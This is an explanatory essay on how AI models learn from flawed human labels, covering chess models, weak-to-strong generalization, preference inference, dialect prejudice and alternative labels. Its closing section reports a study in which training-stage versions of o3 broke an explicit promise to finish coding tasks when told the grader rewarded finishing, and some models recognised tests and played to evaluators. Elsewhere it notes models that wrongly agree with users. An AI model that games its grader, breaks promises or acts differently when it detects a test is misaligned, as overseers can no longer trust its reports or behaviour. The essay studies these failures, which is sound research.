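Chess offers a clear test of the argument because game results measure a model's skill without relying on the judgment of the players it learned from. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained small language models to predict the next move in games from the website Lichess. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, and two others had limits of 1300 and 1500. The models with limits of 1000 and 1300 reached ratings of about 1500, well above any player they had learned from.

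The chess models outplayed the players they learned from only when they nearly always chose the move they rated most probable. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under simple assumptions, a model that plays each move as often as its teachers did cannot beat the best of them. Always choosing the most probable move works like a majority vote. If 40% of players find the best move in a position and the other 60% split evenly among six different blunders, the model always plays the best move. If that 60% all make the same blunder, the model always makes it too.

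Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions, as one would expect if weak players usually play sensibly but blunder in different ways. The model with the 1500 limit did not surpass the players it was trained on. The researchers suspect that better players' moves vary less, which leaves fewer individual blunders for the majority to outvote. Their data support this, although they could measure variety only in common positions, such as openings. They describe the whole effect as the removal of errors, not as evidence that a model can find ideas no human expert would.

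Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI had earlier found a second way for a student to surpass its teacher, described in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. To study whether people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, they used a small model to stand in for the people. They trained the small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a larger model on those labels. The larger model consistently did better than the small one.

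They measured success by the share of the accuracy gap between the two models that the larger one, the student, recovered. If the small model is right 60% of the time, and the student would reach 90% with correct labels but reaches 75% with the small model's labels, it has recovered half the gap. On language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half. When the task was to predict which of two ChatGPT answers people preferred, students usually recovered only about 10%, and almost never more than 20%.

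These gains probably arose because the larger model had already learned a good deal from ordinary text, and the labels mainly showed it which task to do. Averaging several teachers cannot explain them, since each student had only one. Burns and colleagues strengthened the effect by also rewarding the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the labels. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, typical recovery on language tasks rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. However, no method worked on every task, and recovery on the preference task remained poor.

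More training on the teacher's labels could make the student worse. On the preference task, when the teacher was much smaller than the student, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the labels. A later theoretical paper, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), also warns against excessive training, and finds that the main limits on the student are the teacher's quality and the training objective.

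### Mistakes that are easy to copy

Burns and colleagues then tested which kinds of mistakes a student gets rid of. Using a set of science questions, they compared labels that were equally accurate but wrong in different ways, and also tried a mixture:

| Mistakes in the labels | Result |
|---|---|
| Random | The student became much more accurate than its labels |
| Systematic and easy for the student to reproduce | The student did little better than its labels |
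| Systematic, with random mistakes added | The student got back to roughly the teacher's accuracy before the random mistakes |

The third row, where training removed the noise but left the shared bias, is probably the closest to preference data, which contain both.

In a more extreme test, the researchers added the teacher's opinion to each question, so that students could easily copy it. The share of the gap that students recovered fell from around 20% to almost nothing.

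This is a bad sign for preference training, because some of annotators' shared habits look easy to copy. A model can easily detect that an answer is long or agrees with the user. Burns and colleagues also warn that their main results may be too optimistic. Their larger student models were surprisingly bad at reproducing a small model's mistakes, but a future system that has read an enormous amount of human writing may be very good at reproducing human mistakes.

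### Telling wants from mistakes

Researchers could identify the mistakes in these experiments because they had the right answers. Preferences often can't be checked against an outcome like a lost game or an unpaid loan. A developer can't tell that an annotator chose wrongly without knowing what the annotator wanted, and the main evidence of that is the annotator's choice.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that choices alone can never settle this. They describe a person by a reward function *R*, which represents what she wants, and a planner *p*, which turns her wants into actions and includes all her biases. An observer sees only the result, *p*(*R*). For any behaviour and any *R*, some planner makes the two fit. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and decides to match his bet, which ends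 the hand. Two explanations fit:

- Alice wants the money, and her cards make her think she will win.
- Alice wants Bob to win because she is attracted to him, and his confidence makes her think he will.

The same difficulty arises when an annotator picks a flattering answer. She may want honesty but have let the flattery sway her, in which case a developer should discount her choice. Or she may want flattery and have chosen accordingly, in which case the developer should follow her choice.

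Watching her for longer would not solve the problem, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what she would do in every situation. When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, but here some of the simplest theories are useless. One is that she wants nothing and happens to act this way. Another is that she wants exactly what she does and never makes a mistake. A third is that she wants the opposite of everything she does and always gets it wrong. Each requires little more than a description of her behaviour, whereas a realistic theory also has to specify when her biases occur and how strong they are. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the useless theories are about as simple as any theory can be. Their argument that realistic ones are more complicated is informal, but persuasive.

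Reward models get around this problem with the Bradley–Terry formula, which treats people as noisily rational. It assumes that people are more likely to choose an answer the more they value it, and that all their mistakes are random. Any systematic mistake therefore counts as something people want.

Armstrong and Mindermann use the term *normative assumptions* for beliefs about what people want, or how rational they are, that go beyond the observed behaviour. People constantly make such assumptions about one another and often agree, so the theorem does not rule out recognising mistakes. A developer might assume, for example, that the order of two answers on the screen should not matter, or that a choice someone would take back after checking the facts was an error. Such assumptions would help a great deal, but the developer has to supply them in addition to the data.

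### Quick reactions and considered choices

*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the practical side of this difficulty with an imagined smart pantry that learns what to order from what its owner eats. The owner has little self-control around Doritos, so she keeps only a few small bags. The pantry records how quickly she finishes them and orders bigger bags. It has predicted her behaviour correctly, but she is worse off. To learn what she wants, its designers would have to solve the *inversion problem* of working backwards from her behaviour, using some knowledge of psychology.

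Expert judgments create the same problem. Studies suggest that radiologists may make up to 25% more errors at the end of a shift than at the beginning. Kleinberg and colleagues know of no model trained on doctors' readings that adjusts for this, and developers typically do not record how long the doctor had been working. If developers recorded this and assumed that rested doctors judge better, they could give more weight to readings made earlier in a shift.

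In *Automating Automaticity*, Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) tested whether models learn more prejudice from hasty choices. In a laboratory experiment, participants chose films recommended by strangers, whose names suggested that they belonged either to the participant's own group or to another. Participants favoured recommendations from their own group, especially when randomly assigned to choose in a hurry. A recommendation algorithm trained on the hurried choices was also more biased than one trained on the unhurried ones.

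The researchers then examined two Facebook algorithms. News Feed ranks posts from a user's friends, which people tend to scroll through without much thought. People You May Know suggests new friends, a choice users said they made more deliberately. American participants rated how much they wanted to see each post. News Feed ranked posts from friends of another race lower than equally wanted posts from friends of the user's own race. Own-race posts in the least wanted quarter ranked nearly as high as other-race posts in the next quarter up. The friend suggestions showed no detectable bias. In India, the researchers found the same pattern between Hindus and Muslims.

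The laboratory experiment is better evidence that haste matters, because only the time pressure differed. Facebook's two algorithms differ in many other ways, and Agan and colleagues could not see how either works. They also point out that pooling data from many users can spread prejudice, since biased users' clicks may push down posts in the feeds of people who don't share their bias.

Neither test involved annotators, but many annotators also make quick choices between unfamiliar texts. If haste affects them in the same way, a company that pays per comparison may collect more prejudiced judgments than one that pays by the hour.

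### Disagreement is not error

Even careful annotators will disagree about some answers because they value different things. Suppose a company asks 100 people whether its chatbot should tell a certain joke about religion, and 80% of the secular annotators say yes but only 20% of the religious ones do. If 70 of the 100 are secular, 62% of the annotators approve, and a system that follows the majority will tell the joke. If 70 are religious, only 38% approve, and it will refuse. No annotator has made a mistake in either case; the company settled the question, perhaps without realising it, when it decided whom to hire.

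Averaging therefore corrects annotators' errors only when they are trying to answer the same question. When they are answering different questions, averaging is a choice about whose views count, and calling the result unbiased because many people contributed to it hides that choice.

Distinguishing errors from differences in values is partly a matter of judgment. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They also cite a study in which people disagreed about the rational choice in a well-known gambling puzzle, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

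Annotators in the minority sometimes know more than the majority. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon et al., 2026) cites evidence that content moderation disproportionately labels African American English as rude even when the content is not derogatory. If most annotators misread a phrase and the few who speak the dialect understand it, a majority vote will discard the better judgment.

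### Dialect prejudice after preference training

The best-known evidence of a prejudice that preference training failed to remove also comes from dialect. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues gave language models pairs of texts with the same meaning, such as "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" and its equivalent in standard American English. They measured which adjectives each model associated with the speaker, and separately asked the models directly about African Americans.

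For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the two models in the study trained on human feedback, the strongest associations were all positive when the researchers mentioned race and all negative when only the dialect suggested it. The negative associations were worse than any that psychologists had recorded from Americans since such surveys began in 1933. The models in the study also matched speakers of the dialect with less prestigious jobs and more often chose the death penalty for them in invented murder cases.

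An earlier version of the research, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), compared GPT-3, which had no training on human feedback, with GPT-3.5. The later model's open stereotypes were weaker and more favourable, but its hidden stereotypes had not improved. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two models may have differed in other ways. The researchers' explanation is that developers filter out open racism and train against it, but take no comparable measures against the hidden kind.

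Dialect prejudice may persist partly because of how preference training is designed. An annotator compares two answers to one question, so she can reject an openly racist answer. Dialect prejudice appears as a difference between the answers to two questions written in different dialects, and she normally sees only one of those questions. Even an unprejudiced annotator would have little chance to correct it.

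Newer models still show the prejudice, though not in every test:

- *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) tested 19 models. All of them rated texts in African American English as less professional in tone and their writers as less educated, and all rated the writers as less hireable, though five of the hireability gaps were not statistically significant.
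- Kondapally and colleagues had three models rate tweets for traits such as intelligence and politeness. The bias was larger when a model saw both versions side by side, as it might when ranking job applicants. It grew further when the prompt named the dialect, so preference training had not reliably removed even open prejudice.
- Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, found that ten models linked African American English and Nigerian Pidgin with negative descriptions of tenants, neighbours and roommates. The effects were small, only modestly larger than those from a trivial change such as a speaker's favourite colour. Some opposite words also rose together, including "loud" and "quiet" for Nigerian Pidgin, so part of what the test measured may not be prejudice.
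- *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (2026) found little difference between the dialects when three models assigned jobs or judged whether someone was likely to get into trouble. But the models more readily inferred limited schooling or a working-class background from African American English. With only 15 pairs of sentences, the study could have missed moderate differences.

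Together, these results are strong evidence that models still judge speakers by their dialect, but weaker evidence about how often this changes a decision.

### Changing the label

If the bias is in the annotators' choices, the most promising remedy is to train the model on something else, as researchers did when they replaced radiologists' grades with patients' reports of pain. Every alternative still depends on an assumption:

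| What the label records | What it could correct | What the developer has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Choices made slowly, after checking facts | Snap reactions to a name, a tone or a confident manner | Considered choices are closer to what people want |
| Experts' scores on separate criteria | The pull of features outside the criteria, such as length | The experts chose and weighted the criteria well |
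| A model's judgments based on written principles | Annotators' differing private standards | The principles are right and the model applies them fairly |
| The result of a check, such as whether a program runs | Annotators' mistakes about whether an answer works | The check covers what users need |
| Each annotator's choice, kept separate | The disappearance of minority views | Someone can justify whose view to follow |

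The film study provides some experimental support for slower judgments, but slowing down would not remove a prejudice that people still hold after reflection. Expert criteria at least make the standard visible. If a list includes "corrects the user's false belief", annotators have to consider whether a response does so, and outsiders can argue about how much it should count. But experts can share a blind spot, as those radiologists did.

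Written principles are also open to inspection. In Constitutional AI, a method developed at Anthropic, a language model judges answers against a list of principles. Burns and colleagues note that the method still begins with a round of training on human preferences. Constitutional AI also replaces annotators' prejudices with those of the judging model. The study of 19 models is a warning because it tested them in a similar role, as annotators of text.

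Kondapally and colleagues tried changing the labels directly, by training a model to give tweets in African American English the same ratings it had given the standard English versions. This reduced the bias for some traits when the model rated tweets one at a time, but the improvement was inconsistent when it was given both versions together. The method assumes that the rating for standard English is the right one, which is reasonable for a trait such as laziness, where dialect should make no difference.

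Checkable outcomes are the strongest remedy for annotator bias where they exist, because a program passes or fails its tests regardless of what an annotator thinks of its style. Most advice cannot be checked this way, and tests can miss what people care about.

Recording disagreement lets a developer distinguish annotators who are divided from annotators who all hold a weak preference, though it does not remove any bias. The developer could then weight groups deliberately or let users choose between systems. Giving each user the answers they prefer is risky, however, because giving models a profile of the user made them wrongly agree with the user more often.

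### Models that learn to please the grader

A better label also has less effect if the AI system learns to predict what its *grader* will reward instead of learning the behaviour its developers intended. The grader is the automated process that scores the system's answers, such as a reward model or a set of tests. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, a system that learned to predict the grader acts the same as one that learned the intended behaviour.

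In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell them apart. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a capability-focused training run with no safety training, and trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and the other's said the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that could be finished only by breaking an explicit promise.

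| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version had broken its promise about as often before it saw any documents, so the documents did not teach it to be dishonest. Information that the grader rewarded honesty changed its behaviour. The tendency to side with the grader also grew during training, on average across 14 sets of coding tasks, though the amount varied by task. These were intermediate versions, not the o3 that OpenAI released, so the figures do not show how the released model behaves.

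The result gives a reason to doubt that a capable model will use its knowledge to correct its annotators' mistakes, because the same knowledge can help it predict them. A model that has learned that its grader favours agreement could detect a user's error and still endorse it, and more training with that grader would reward it for doing so.

Højmark and colleagues can copy a model and give each copy different information, an advantage over anyone trying to work out what Alice wants. But the method is not easy to apply. When they simply described the grader's preferences in a prompt, some models identified the prompt as a test and chose whatever they predicted the evaluators would approve of.
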